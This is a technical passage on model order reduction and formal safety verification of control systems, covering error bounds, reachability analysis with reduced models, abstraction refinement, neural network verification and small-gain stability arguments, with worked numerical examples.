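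Incremental balancing compares pairs of solutions instead, and differential balancing compares solutions that are infinitely close together. For a model x′ = f(x) + Bu, y = Cx, a tractable version looks for two constant matrices P and Q such that

J(x)P + PJ(x)ᵀ + BBᵀ ≤ 0

J(x)ᵀQ + QJ(x) + CᵀC ≤ 0

at every state x. Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and "≤ 0" means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. For a linear model J(x) is just A, and these are the Lyapunov equations with "=" relaxed to "≤". If positive definite P and Q exist, f(−x) = −f(x) and both models start from zero, the proof for linear models carries over. The error is again at most twice the sum of the discarded values times the size of the input, with the square roots of the eigenvalues of PQ as the values.

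This is as good a guarantee as one could ask for, but it requires a strong assumption. The second inequality implies that the distance between two solutions with the same input, measured with Q, never grows. There are also infinitely many inequalities to check, one for each state. Sometimes a few are enough. For example, if the only nonlinear part is an amplifier whose gain varies between two limits, J(x) always lies on the line between two fixed matrices, and only those two need checking. In general, though, the Gramians are very hard to compute for nonlinear methods that offer error bounds, according to Redmann and Werner (2025) in *Signature-Based Universal Bilinear Approximations for Nonlinear Systems and Model Order Reduction*.

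Quadratic terms violate the assumption. In x′ = −x + x², the slope of the right-hand side is −1 + 2x, which has no upper limit, so no finite L holds for all states. Quadratic terms are common in models of fluid flow, and engineers can turn many other nonlinear models into quadratic ones by adding variables. For example, setting w = x² turns x′ = −x³ into x′ = −xw and w′ = −2w².

*Tree-based solution representations for quadratic bilinear systems and their consequences* (Redmann, 2026) proves an error bound for balanced truncation of quadratic models, which may also contain bilinear terms. In a bilinear term, an input multiplies a state variable, as when a fan cools a room in proportion to both its speed and the temperature difference. The bound limits the peak output error over a finite horizon, as a safety limit requires. It is the product of two factors, one depending on the full and reduced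 models and the other on the input.

Both models must start from zero, suitable Gramians must exist, and a certain series in the input must converge. If there are no bilinear terms, it is enough for the horizon length times the largest input to stay below √2. Over ten time units, that allows inputs up to 0.14 in the model's units. The condition is not necessary, but it shows that the theory works best for small inputs or short runs.

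Once the reduced model exists, an engineer can compute the bound by solving quadratic matrix equations as large as the full model. Small discarded values make the bound small for purely bilinear models, but whether they do so for quadratic ones is still an open question, according to Redmann. For a quadratic model, the engineer therefore has to build a reduced model and evaluate the bound to find out whether the reduced model is any good.

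Redmann and Werner approximate the output by a weighted sum of repeated integrals of the input, which together are called its signature. They fit the weights to data, so they need neither nonlinear Gramians nor the original equations. The integrals obey a bilinear model whose size depends only on the number of inputs and the highest order of integral used, not on the size of the original model. With one input and integrals up to order ten, it has 2,047 states. Redmann and Werner then reduce this bilinear model with a version of balanced truncation made for finite horizons, because earlier error analyses generally assume stability and the signature model is unstable. The underlying theorem guarantees that, for a bounded set of inputs, some choice of weights approximates the output as closely as desired, but it gives no error bound for weights fitted to a particular set of data.

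### Moving fronts

Balanced truncation and reduced-basis methods both approximate the state as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns. For some problems, no small set of patterns is accurate enough. The Kolmogorov n-width measures this limitation. It is the smallest worst-case error, across all the problem's solutions, that any reduced model built from n fixed patterns can have.

The error is easy to bound for heat conduction in a rod of length 1 with a diffusion coefficient of 1 and both ends held at zero. The starting profile can be any whose size, the square root of the integral of its square, is at most 1. After 0.1 time units, a sine wave with k half-waves shrinks to exp(−0.1π²k²) times its original height. The first three sine waves (k = 1, 2, 3) therefore reproduce every possible profile at that moment with an error of at most 0.00000014.

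Hot water pushing cold water along a pipe is hard to approximate by combining n fixed patterns. Suppose the temperature is 1 behind the front and 0 ahead of it, and the front can be anywhere in a pipe of length 1. If the pipe is divided into 2n equal pieces, two profiles with fronts at opposite ends of the same piece differ by 1 on that piece and 0 elsewhere. These 2n differences are at right angles to each other, and each has size 1/√(2n). The n patterns span at most n independent directions, half as many as the differences, so for at least one difference, every combination of the patterns has an error of at least 1/(2√n). The error for one of the two profiles that form this difference is therefore at least half that, 1/(4√n).

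An error of 0.01 thus takes at least 625 patterns, and an error of 0.001 at least 62,500. Better training data would not lower these minimums, because they apply even to the best possible patterns. The procedure that keeps adding the worst-reproduced solution comes close to those, as Kleikamp and colleagues note.

Still, one number, the position of the front, fully describes each of these profiles. A reduced model that stores this position and shifts a fixed pattern along the pipe can be very small, although it is no longer a weighted sum of fixed patterns. The residual bound also applies to this model, since calculating the bound requires only the approximate solution and the full equations. But if the front is steep and the reduced model moves it at slightly the wrong speed, the residual is large.

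## Proving a safety limit with a reduced model

Once an engineer has a reduced model, proving a safety limit takes a few more steps. Han and Krogh (2004), in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Control Systems Using Reduced-Order Models*, describe them for linear plants:

1. Compute the set of outputs that the reduced model can reach, for all allowed inputs and starting states.
2. Bound the difference between the two models' outputs under the same conditions.
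3. Enlarge the reachable set by that bound in every direction.
4. Check whether the enlarged set touches the unsafe region.

If it doesn't, the full model is safe, because each output of the full model lies within the error bound of some output of the reduced one. The engineer uses the full model only in step 2, and only to simulate it. In Han and Krogh's experiments, the simulation took negligible time compared with computing a reachable set.

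Because both models are linear, the error is the sum of two parts. One comes from the inputs when both models start at zero, and the other from the starting states when there is no input. The engineer can bound each part separately and add the bounds.

### Energy and peaks

The Enns and Glover bound can't be used for the first part because it limits the error's energy rather than its peak. In the two-state example, it guarantees that the size of the error (the square root of its energy) is at most 0.0647 times the size of the input. An input held at 1 for 100 time units has size 10, so the bound allows an error of size up to 0.647. An error that stays at 1 for 0.4 time units has size 0.63, so the bound doesn't rule it out.

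The right measure is the peak-to-peak gain, the largest ratio of the output's peak to the input's peak. It can be calculated from the impulse response h(t) = Ce^(At)B, which is the output after a very short pulse of input with area 1. The output at any moment is a weighted sum of all earlier inputs, and h(t) is the weight of the input from t time units before. If the input can vary between −1 and 1, the worst case is an input of 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. The peak-to-peak gain is therefore the integral of |h(t)| from zero to infinity. The same integral gives the worst-case peak error for such inputs when h is the difference between the two models' impulse responses.

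The integral covers infinite time, so a simulation that stops early can underestimate it. In the two-state example, stopping after 3 time units gives a peak-to-peak error of 0.153, while the full value is 0.183. The smaller number is a valid bound only for runs of up to 3 time units. Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992) solve this problem for models that advance in discrete time steps in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*. They add up the absolute values of the impulse response up to a cutoff, then use the Hankel singular values of the remaining part to bound its contribution. Their upper and lower bounds get closer together as the cutoff moves later.

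### A peak bound known in advance

The peak error of balanced truncation also has an a priori bound. Lam and Anderson (1992), in *L1 impulse response error bound for balanced truncation*, published one bound of this kind, and Han and Krogh use the following, where r is the number of states kept:

peak error ≤ 4[(2r + 1)σ_{r+1} + … + (2n − 1)σₙ] × peak input

Each discarded value σⱼ thus counts 4(2j − 1) times. For one input, one output and distinct values, this weight follows from removing the states one at a time, starting with the last. The error system for removing state j has 2j − 1 states, j from the model before the cut and j − 1 from the model after it. None of its Hankel singular values exceeds its H-infinity norm, which is at most 2σⱼ. Its peak-to-peak gain is at most twice the sum of its Hankel singular values, a bound Balakrishnan and Boyd also use. The gain is therefore at most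 2 × (2j − 1) × 2σⱼ = 4(2j − 1)σⱼ.

Tran and colleagues print the same formula with a 2 in place of the 4, and that version can give a bound below the true error. If an engineer reduces 1/(s + 1) + 200/(s + 10,000) to one state, their formula gives a bound of 0.060, but the true peak-to-peak error is 0.079.

### The two-state example continued

Suppose the input of the two-state plant may vary arbitrarily between −1 and 1, and both models start at zero. The reduced model's output then stays below 1.035 and the full model's below 1.1. Both outputs come arbitrarily close to these values when the input stays at 1. The computed peak-to-peak error is 0.183, so the enlarged reachable set extends to 1.219. The table shows what this proves for four upper limits on the output.

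| Limit | Reduced model alone | Reduced model with error margin | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | passes | proved safe | safe |
| 1.20 | passes | undecided | safe |
| 1.05 | passes | undecided | unsafe |
| 0.80 | fails | proved unsafe | unsafe |

With a limit of 1.05, an engineer who checked only the reduced model would have declared an unsafe plant safe. With a limit of 0.80, the engineer could use the margin to prove the plant unsafe. Some input drives the reduced model to almost 1.035, and under the same input the full model must come within 0.183 of that, so it reaches at least 0.85.

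The a priori bound is 4 × 3 × 0.0323, or 0.388, so the engineer can use it to prove only limits above 1.423. Proving a limit of 1.25 requires the computed error.

The limit of 1.20 stays undecided because the procedure adds the worst error to the worst output, although no single input produces both. The error is largest when the input stays at 1 for a long time, switches to −1 for about 0.84 time units and returns to 1 for the last 0.13. The full model's output is then 0.04 and the reduced model's is −0.14, both far from the limit. A margin equal to the energy bound of 0.0647 would have given exactly the right answer here, 1.1, but only because both models reach their peaks under a constant input.

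### Starting states

Now suppose that x₁ and x₂ may each start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Han and Krogh bound the resulting error by simulating both models with no input, starting from each corner of the box of starting states. Checking the corners is enough because the error at any time depends linearly on the starting state, so its largest size over the box occurs at a corner. In the example, the worst corner is x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = 0.1, where the outputs differ by 0.093 at the start, after which the error fades.

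The error from the inputs builds up over time, while the error from the starting states has almost vanished by the time the output nears its peak. The engineer can therefore enlarge the set at each moment by only the error possible at that moment. The enlarged set then extends to 1.219, which is below the limit of 1.25, so the proof succeeds. Adding the two worst errors together would give a margin of 0.276 and extend the set to 1.311, too far to prove the limit.

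### A throttle with seven states

Han and Krogh tested the procedure on an electronic throttle model with seven state variables. The verification tools of the time could handle fewer than about six to eight. The throttle had to enter a band between 0.95 and 1.05 within 0.2 seconds and never overshoot it.

| States kept | A priori bound | Computed bounds for the two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0069 | 0.0000004 and 0.0000004 |
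| 5 | 0.1116 | 0.0032 and 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.7478 | 0.0478 and 0.0053 |

For the five-state model, the a priori bound is too large to be useful, because the band extends only 0.05 to either side of 1. The computed bounds are very small compared with the band, and Han and Krogh used them to prove both requirements.

The throttle's controller reads the output every 20 milliseconds and sets one input to 1 or −1 depending on a sign. The error bound assumes that both models receive the same input, so it would no longer apply if the sign ever differed between the full and reduced models. The enlarged set therefore has to lie entirely on one side of zero at every reading. If it does, both models get the same next input, and the proof can continue to the next reading. The four-state model failed this test at one reading, where its enlarged set contained values of both signs, so the reduced model could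 have switched when the full model did not.

### From eight states to a thousand

Tran and colleagues applied the approach to six linear models with up to 1,006 states. They ran SpaceEx, a program that computes reachable sets, on each full model with a two-hour limit. The table compares these runs with the total time taken to find and check the smallest reduced model they tried.

| Model | Full states | Reduced states | Time for full model | Time with reduction |
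|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 8 | 4 | 27 s | 18 s |
| Helicopter | 28 | 10 | 287 s | 81 s |
| Building | 48 | 6 | 893 s | 44 s |
| Partial differential equation | 84 | 6 | over 2 hours | 402 s |
| Space station | 270 | 10 | over 2 hours | 85 s |
| Test model "FOM" | 1,006 | 10 | over 2 hours | 83 s |

A fast calculation doesn't always produce a proof. The building's output has to stay below 0.008. The method that took 44 seconds gives an error bound of 0.012, which is larger than the limit, so the check fails if the reduced model's output is ever zero or more. Simulating from every corner gives a bound of 0.0058, so the check passes if the reduced model's output stays below 0.0022.

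Tran and colleagues compared four ways to bound the error. The first simulates from all corners, as Han and Krogh did. The second solves an optimization problem for the starting states and simulates the effect of the inputs. The third uses formulas for both parts and needs the least computation. The fourth is an older method based on approximate bisimulation, a relation that keeps the outputs of two systems within a fixed tolerance. For the helicopter with ten states, the unsafe region begins where the second output reaches 10. The first three methods bound the error in that output by 0.038, 0.053 and 1.9, while the older method gives 160 for both outputs together. With a margin of 160, the reduced model's second output would have to stay below −150 to guarantee that the full model avoids the unsafe region. Tran and colleagues attribute the large value to badly conditioned matrices, which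 amplify small numerical errors.

They also kept a separate error bound for each output, which makes the margins smaller. For example, if the errors in two outputs are at most 0.1 and 0.3, a limit on the first output needs a margin of only 0.1. With a single bound on the length of the error vector, that limit would need a margin of 0.32. If the limit applies to y₁ + 2y₂, the margin is 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7.

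Tran and colleagues' seventh benchmark switches between two modes, in which a pair of motors turn in opposite directions. At every switch the state returns to a known set of starting values, so the error can't accumulate from one mode to the next. The unsafe regions are ellipses in the plane of the two outputs. To allow for the error of a five-state model, they enlarged each ellipse by 57 percent in every direction, and the reachable set still didn't overlap any of them.

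### Loose bounds and simulated bounds

The third output of the space station model must stay between −0.0005 and 0.0005. For the ten-state version, the formula of Tran and colleagues bounds the error from the inputs by 1.7 (with the correct factor of 4, it would be 3.4). That is thousands of times the limit, so no reduced model could pass with such a margin. The bound is so large because the formula multiplies each discarded value by a weight that grows with its rank, from 21 for the 11th value to 539 for the 270th, before applying the factor in front. A long tail of tiny values can produce a very large bound even when the reduced model is very accurate.

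The simulated errors from the inputs were all below 0.0001. Tran and colleagues combined these with a formula for the starting states, which brought the margin for the third output to 0.0003. The reduced model then had to stay within 0.0002 of zero, and it did. Most of the margin comes from the starting states, and the printed formula for that part lacks a square root that its proof requires, so anyone relying on this result should recompute it first.

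A simulated bound can be slightly below the true error, because the simulation program advances in small steps and rounds its numbers. Even a small shortfall makes the proof unsound. Tran and colleagues therefore suggest assuming that the numerical error is below some percentage of the result, and enlarging the result by that percentage. In the two-state example, an allowance of 5 percent raises the margin from 0.183 to 0.193, which is still small enough to prove the limit of 1.25. But the engineer has to justify the assumed percentage, for instance by using a solver with guaranteed error bounds. The space station margin is just the sum of its two parts and includes no such allowance.

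### Checking the full model directly

The space station model can be checked without being reduced. In *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) checked it at full size in under two minutes, along with eight other models, the largest of which had 10,923 dimensions. Their method works because the effects of different starting values in a linear model add up. The program runs the model once for each state variable, with that variable starting at 1 and all others at 0. It can then work out the result for any starting state by adding multiples of these runs. With n state variables, n runs replace the 2ⁿ runs from the corners. At each time step, the program solves an optimization problem to determine whether any allowed starting state leads to the unsafe region. If one does, the program returns that state, so the engineer can confirm the violation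 with an ordinary simulation.

This analysis revealed an error in one of the test problems, a model of a beam. The people who set its safety limit had chosen it after running simulations, none of which crossed it. Bak and Duggirala found that the beam can exceed the limit after about 16 time units. The model has 49 variables with uncertain starting values, and simulating every combination of the highest and lowest starting values would have taken at least nine million years on Bak and Duggirala's computer.

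*Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster* (Bak, 2018) reduced the time for the largest model, with the finest time step, from 24 hours to 3.4 seconds. If the limit concerns only one output, the program only has to compute how strongly that output depends on each starting value. A single run of the model with its matrix A transposed gives all of these dependences. The same technique would also work on the error system of a reduced model. For the space station, three runs, one for each output, could replace the 2²⁷⁰ corner simulations that made Han and Krogh's method impossible.

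These direct checks can miss safety violations. Bak and Duggirala checked only the ends of the time steps, so with a step of 0.1 they missed a violation in the building model at about 0.07. Bak also notes a small chance that numerical inaccuracy hides a violation, which is similar to the problem with simulated error bounds.

Both papers also assume that each input, though unknown, stays constant during a run. In a structure that vibrates, a varying input can cause much larger motion than a constant one. For example, a constant input of 1 moves a lightly damped spring with the equation y″ + 0.02y′ + y = u to at most 1.97, but an input that switches between 1 and −1 in rhythm with the vibration can drive it to about 64.

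Other direct methods allow inputs to vary in any way within their bounds. Althoff, who developed one of them, expects modern tools to outperform Han and Krogh's procedure even without reducing the model. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves more time by taking the largest time steps that still prove the limit. Large steps make the computed set bigger than necessary, which doesn't matter far from the unsafe region. If the set touches that region, the program goes back one step and tries a smaller one. The method was faster than the other tools tested on a collection of large models, but a different limit requires a new calculation.

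For a stable linear model with a few thousand states, an engineer should therefore try a direct check first. Reduction makes more sense when the full model is nonlinear or too large for a direct check. In *Certified Reachable Sets for Nonlinear Reaction–Diffusion Systems*, Ouchdiri, Maghenem and colleagues (2026) start from nonlinear equations for substances that react while they spread, which have infinitely many states. They approximate the equations on a mesh, reduce the mesh model and compute the reachable set of the result. They then enlarge that set by explicit bounds on the mesh error and the reduction error, which hold for a range of parameter values. The enlarged set contains everything that the original equations can reach, so a proof based on it also covers the mesh error. When the equations are missing, *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification* (2025) constructs a reduced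 model from data, with a guarantee on how far its outputs can be from those of the original system.

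## Refining a model when the proof is inconclusive

With a limit of 1.20, the reduced model of the two-state plant and its error margin did not prove that the plant is safe, although it is. The engineer then needs a better model or a better error bound. Computer scientists developed a systematic procedure for improving models with finitely many states, such as those of computer chips.

### Merging states

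The simplest way to shrink a finite model is to merge some of its states. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Merging green and yellow into one state called "go" produces a smaller model, called an abstraction. The abstraction can move from one state to another whenever some original state in the first can move to some original state in the second. So it can move from red to go and from go to red, and also from go to go, because the real light moves from green to yellow.

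Merging states this way keeps every real sequence but can add false ones. When green and yellow are merged into "go", the real sequence red, green, yellow, red becomes red, go, go, red. The abstraction can also stay on "go" forever, which the real light never does.

The general condition is called a simulation relation. It is a set of pairs, each made up of one state of the full model and one state of the abstraction, such that:

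- the two states in a pair give the same output;
- whenever the full model can move to a new state, the abstraction can move from the paired state to a partner of that new state;
- every starting state of the full model has a partner among the abstraction's starting states.

The abstraction can match every path in the full model move by move, with the same outputs, so if the full model can reach an unsafe state, the abstraction can too. Therefore, if the abstraction has no path to an unsafe state, neither does the full model. But the full model may not be able to match every move of the abstraction, so a violation found in the abstraction may not occur in the full model. If the matching works in both directions, the relation is a bisimulation and every violation is real, but this stricter condition usually allows fewer states to be merged.

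A conclusion about a simplified model carries over to the detailed model only once someone has established how the two are related. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) had GPT-4o simplify descriptions of what an agent can do, for example by replacing "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" with "book accommodation". Planning software and human experts checked the results, which were generally useful in simple cases. But Banihashemi and colleagues did not prove that the simplified descriptions were sound, so a safety proof based on one would not yet apply to the detailed description.

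### Replaying a violation

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, the procedure of Clarke and colleagues, finds out whether a violation is real and uses the false ones to improve the abstraction:

1. Check the abstraction. If no path leads to an unsafe state, the full model is safe.
2. If there is such a path, replay it on the full model. Begin with all real starting states inside the path's first merged state. At each step, work out every state that the full model can move to, and keep those inside the next merged state on the path.
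3. If any states are left at the end of the path, the violation is real.
4. If none are left at some step, the violation is false. Split the merged state where the replay got stuck, so that the states the replay reached are separate from those that have the onward move. Then go back to step 1.

Suppose a model has states 0 to 5 and starts in state 0. Its moves are 0→1, 1→2, 2→2, 3→4 and 4→5, and state 5 is unsafe. The model is safe because it reaches state 2 and stays there. An abstraction merges states 2 and 3 into one state, M. M has a move to itself because of state 2, and a move to state 4 because of state 3. The abstraction therefore contains the path 0, 1, M, 4, 5, which ends in the unsafe state.

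The replay starts in state 0, moves to 1 and then to 2, which lies inside M. The next state on the path is 4, but the only move from 2 leads back to 2, so the replay cannot continue. Step 4 splits M to separate state 2, which the replay reached, from state 3, which has the move to 4. After the split, only states 0, 1 and 2 are reachable, which proves safety.

Here the split restores the full model, so the merging saved nothing. It would have been better to merge 0, 1 and 2 into one state and 3 and 4 into another. No move leads out of the first group, so this three-state abstraction proves safety immediately. It is smaller than the five-state abstraction that failed, so the way to fix a failed proof may be to merge different states rather than fewer.

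A merged state can also contain states that the replay did not reach and that have no onward move. These can go on either side of the split, but the choice affects the size of the new abstraction. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. Their program puts all such states with those that have the onward move. This split always removes the false path but may create more states than necessary.

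In a finite model the procedure always ends, because each split makes a merged state smaller. At worst it ends with the full model, but it can end much sooner. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which engineers had already simplified by hand to about 500 registers. Two other checking programs could not handle the design. Their program simplified 144 of about 350 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

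### Matching within a tolerance

Exact matching is too strict for continuous systems, since the outputs of a full and a reduced model of a house, for example, will hardly ever be equal. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relax this requirement. In an approximate bisimulation, the outputs of paired states may differ by up to a tolerance δ, but every move in one model must still have a matching move in the other. Every output of the full model is then within δ of a possible output of the reduced model. The engineer therefore enlarges the unsafe set by δ, or equivalently the reachable set, and checks that the reduced model stays safe.

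To find δ, the engineer looks for a function V of the two models' states that is always at least as large as the distance between their outputs. For any move in one model, there must also be a matching move in the other that keeps V from increasing. With these matching moves, the outputs never differ by more than the starting value of V. The engineer pairs each starting state with the starting state of the other model that makes V smallest, and δ is the largest of these smallest values.

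This settles the limit of 1.20. The two-state plant is x₁' = −x₁ + u, x₂' = −10x₂ + u, with output x₁ + x₂ and an input between −1 and 1. As the reduced model, simply delete the fast part, which leaves z' = −z + u with output z. Give both models the same input and take

V = |x₁ − z| + max(|x₂|, 0.1).

The outputs differ by x₁ + x₂ − z, whose size is at most V. The first term of V shrinks because the input cancels out of the difference between x₁ and z. The second term cannot grow because whenever |x₂| is above 0.1, the decay of 10|x₂| exceeds any allowed input. If z starts equal to x₁, and x₂ starts between −0.1 and 0.1, then V starts at 0.1, so δ is 0.1.

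The reduced model's output stays below 1 if it starts below 1, so the plant's output stays below 1.1. Balanced truncation, which also kept one state, needed a margin of 0.183. It has a smaller H-infinity error than deleting the fast part, but a larger peak error. So a different model of the same size is worth trying before adding states.

Sometimes the reduced model does need more states. Girard and Pappas tested a linear model with 100 states and six unstable internal directions. A reduced model with only those six directions could not settle whether the system was safe, but one with ten states proved that it was. The whole check took less than one second with six states and about four seconds with ten, while computing the reachable set of the full model alone took 51 seconds. Six states might have been enough if the system had stayed further from the unsafe region.

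The tolerance depends heavily on V, and a poor choice of V can make the tolerance useless. Tran and colleagues used a method of this kind to obtain the margin of 160 for the helicopter.

### Four ways to refine

The equation x' = x² from the first section also left a question open. The calculation showed that if x starts at some z between 1 and 1.25, it stays within 1/8 of z + z²t until time 1/8. This proved that x stays below 1.6 during that time, but not that it stays below 1.5. The table shows the results of four refinements.

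| Refinement | Change in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed model | add the term z³t² and use a band of 1/100 | x stays below 1.486 |
| Tighter bound | same model, band of 1/20 | x stays below 1.496 |
| Splitting the region | same band of 1/8, starting values up to 1.19 only | x stays below 1.493 for these |
| Shorter horizon | same band of 1/8, stop at time 0.08 | x stays below 1.5 until then |

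The narrower bands pass the same check as the original one. Working out the integral term by term shows that the new curve stays within 0.0493 of the approximate solution for the band of 1/20, and within 0.0086 for the band of 1/100.

A more detailed model often helps most, but the engineer has to compute a new reachable set for a larger system. Alternatively, the engineer can keep the same model and tighten the bound. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that does this automatically for linear models, without reducing them. The program computes an outer set that contains the reachable set and exceeds it by no more than a chosen error. Shrinking the outer set by that error gives an inner set, which the system can certainly reach. If the inner set touches the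 unsafe region, the system is unsafe. If only the outer set touches it, the program reduces the error and repeats the check.

On ten benchmark problems with up to 1,000 states, this took between one and four rounds, and the program correctly identified the two unsafe ones. But if some state variable starts at an exactly known value and no uncertain input affects it, the inner set is empty, so the program can prove safety but not a violation.

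Splitting the region limits the extra work to the part where the proof failed. In the example, only starting values above 1.19 still need a tighter bound or a better model. But the number of pieces doubles each time the engineer halves the range of another variable, so splitting only works if the proof fails mostly because of a few variables.

A proof over a shorter horizon is easier but covers less time. But if the set reached at the end of the horizon lies inside the starting set, the same proof applies again from there, and so covers all later times. This is impossible for x' = x², where x only grows, but may be possible for a stable plant with a well-chosen starting set.

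### Neural networks

Engineers can also reduce a neural network, which consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the sum. For a given set of inputs, many neurons often have almost constant outputs. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) merges such neurons and keeps track of the error. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.98 and 1, and the next neuron multiplies these outputs by 3 and −2. Their weighted sum lies between 0.94 and 1.04, so the reduced network can drop both neurons and add an unknown number from that range instead. If the reduced network is safe for every such number, the original network is safe too.

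The reduced network is generally valid only for the set of inputs used to build it. If it yields a false violation, the remedy is again to refine it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the verification software replaces the small network with larger, more precise ones until it can decide whether the property holds.

A network that controls a plant is harder to check, because its outputs change the plant's state, which determines its next inputs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program for this case that encloses every nonlinear function, in both the plant and the network, between two linear bounds. These bounds are tighter over a smaller range, so if the result is inconclusive, the program splits a range and checks both halves.

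CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or the range of a neuron's input sum. The second kind of split is especially useful for a common type of neuron that outputs zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, because splitting at zero makes the neuron exactly linear on each side. CLIPPER chooses a split by estimating which one would tighten the final bound most, whereas the procedure of Clarke and colleagues chooses it by replaying a false path.

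Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition. The required property holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it for six. No tool in the comparison proved it for the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking problem with four. The docking problem is small, so the number of state variables can't be the only obstacle.

One source of error is that CLIPPER encloses the possible states at each step in a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the plant turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it has twice the area, and this excess can build up from step to step. This is probably why one navigation problem took CLIPPER 865 seconds but took CORA, a rival tool that uses more flexible shapes, only 265. Splitting at later time steps helps somewhat, making the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting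 only the starting region into the same number of pieces.

These proofs also concern a simplified plant. Following the competition's guidelines, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with discrete time steps and held the rate of change constant within each step. A proof for the original equations would need an additional bound on the error this causes.

### When refinement does not settle the question

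A continuous system has infinitely many states, so an engineer can keep splitting regions without ever reaching the full model. If a plant's outputs come arbitrarily close to the limit without crossing it, the plant is safe, but no method with a positive error can prove it. Programs therefore stop after a set number of refinements or a set amount of time.

*A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) applies the replay procedure to continuous systems by dividing the state space into cells and treating each cell as a merged state. The replay then works with whole regions, which a program usually has to enlarge slightly to compute. If an enlarged region does not overlap the next cell on the path, the path is false. If the regions overlap the cells at every step, the violation may still come from the enlargement,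 so the engineer has to find an actual starting state that leads to the unsafe region.

Every replay also relies on the full model being right. Suppose that the real machine in the six-state example can also move from state 2 to state 3, but the full model lacks this move. The path 0, 1, M, 4, 5 then points to a real danger, since the machine can go from 0 through every state to 5. But the replay would get stuck at state 2, so the procedure would dismiss the path as false, remove it by splitting M, and wrongly declare the machine safe.

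If there is no full model, developers can try the path on the real machine, although each run tests only one starting state. If they have a simulator but don't know its equations, they can also build the abstraction from samples, but this gives only a statistical guarantee. In one example, Peper and colleagues divide a vehicle's state space into 1,000 equal cells. From 10,000 random samples, they conclude with 95 percent confidence that unseen moves have a total probability below 10 percent.

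However, a random sample has only a 0.1 percent chance of falling into any given cell, so no single move between cells can be more likely than that. The abstraction could therefore meet the guarantee and still lack any particular move, including one into an unsafe cell. By the same formula, lowering the bound from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would take at least 85 million samples, and the abstraction could still lack moves that start from only a small part of a cell.

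## Choosing actions with a reduced model

The error bounds in the earlier sections assume that the full and reduced models receive the same input. This assumption fails when a controller computes the input from the output. If the full model's output differs slightly from the reduced model's, the controller gives the full model a slightly different input, which changes its output again. The difference can grow with each pass through this loop, even if the reduced model predicts very accurately under every fixed input.

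### A gain that only the reduced model tolerates

Take a plant with the transfer function

P(s) = 1/((s + 1)(0.01s + 1)²).

The system has one slow part, which takes about one time unit to respond, and two lags that are a hundred times faster, perhaps in a valve and a sensor. The obvious reduced model leaves out the fast lags and keeps P_r(s) = 1/(s + 1). The H-infinity norm of the difference between the full and reduced models is 0.0197, so the size of the output error is never more than 2 percent of the size of the input. Under a constant input, both models' outputs settle at the same value.

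A proportional controller sets u = k(r − y), where r is the target output and k is the gain. The reduced model then becomes y' = −(1 + k)y + kr, which is stable for every positive k, and its output settles at k/(1 + k) times the target. A higher gain brings the output closer to the target and gets it there faster, so an engineer who looks only at the reduced model would see no reason to limit it. With a gain of 300, the output in this model would settle within 0.4 percent of the target.

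The full model behaves differently. With the controller attached, its motion depends on the roots of

0.0001s³ + 0.0201s² + 1.02s + 1 + k = 0.

All roots have negative real parts exactly when 0.0201 × 1.02 is greater than 0.0001(1 + k), and disturbances then die out. The loop is therefore unstable above a gain of 204. At a gain of 300, the output oscillates with an amplitude that doubles every 0.08 time units.

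At a frequency of 101, the two fast lags add enough delay to invert the output relative to the input, so a controller meant to push against a deviation reinforces it. The plant shrinks a wave of this frequency by a factor of 204, so a controller gain above 204 more than offsets the shrinkage and the deviation grows. The two models' outputs differ at this frequency by only 0.011 times the input, but the reduced model's output is itself just 0.0099 times the input, so the relative error is more than 100 percent.

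### The small-gain condition

An engineer can rule out this kind of instability with a bound on the error alone. Let E = P_r − P be the error system and w its output when it receives the input u. The real output is then P_r u − w, and putting this into the controller's formula gives

u = k/(1 + kP_r) × (r + w).

The factor in front equals k(s + 1)/(s + 1 + k). It multiplies slow signals by about 1 and very fast ones by almost k, so its H-infinity norm is k. With ε for the norm of E and ‖u‖ for the size of u, this means that

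‖w‖ ≤ ε‖u‖ and ‖u‖ ≤ k(‖r‖ + ‖w‖).

Together, these two inequalities give ‖u‖ ≤ k‖r‖/(1 − kε) if kε < 1. Both hold up to any moment, so the input cannot grow without limit. The real loop is therefore stable if the error system and the reduced loop are both stable and the product of their norms is below 1, which is called the small-gain condition. For ε = 0.0197, the condition guarantees stability for gains up to about 50.

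The condition is safe because it covers every error of that size. For example, the plant (1 − 0.02s)/(s + 1) differs from the same reduced model by at most 0.02, and its loop is unstable at every gain above 50. An engineer who knows only the size of the error therefore can't safely use a higher gain.

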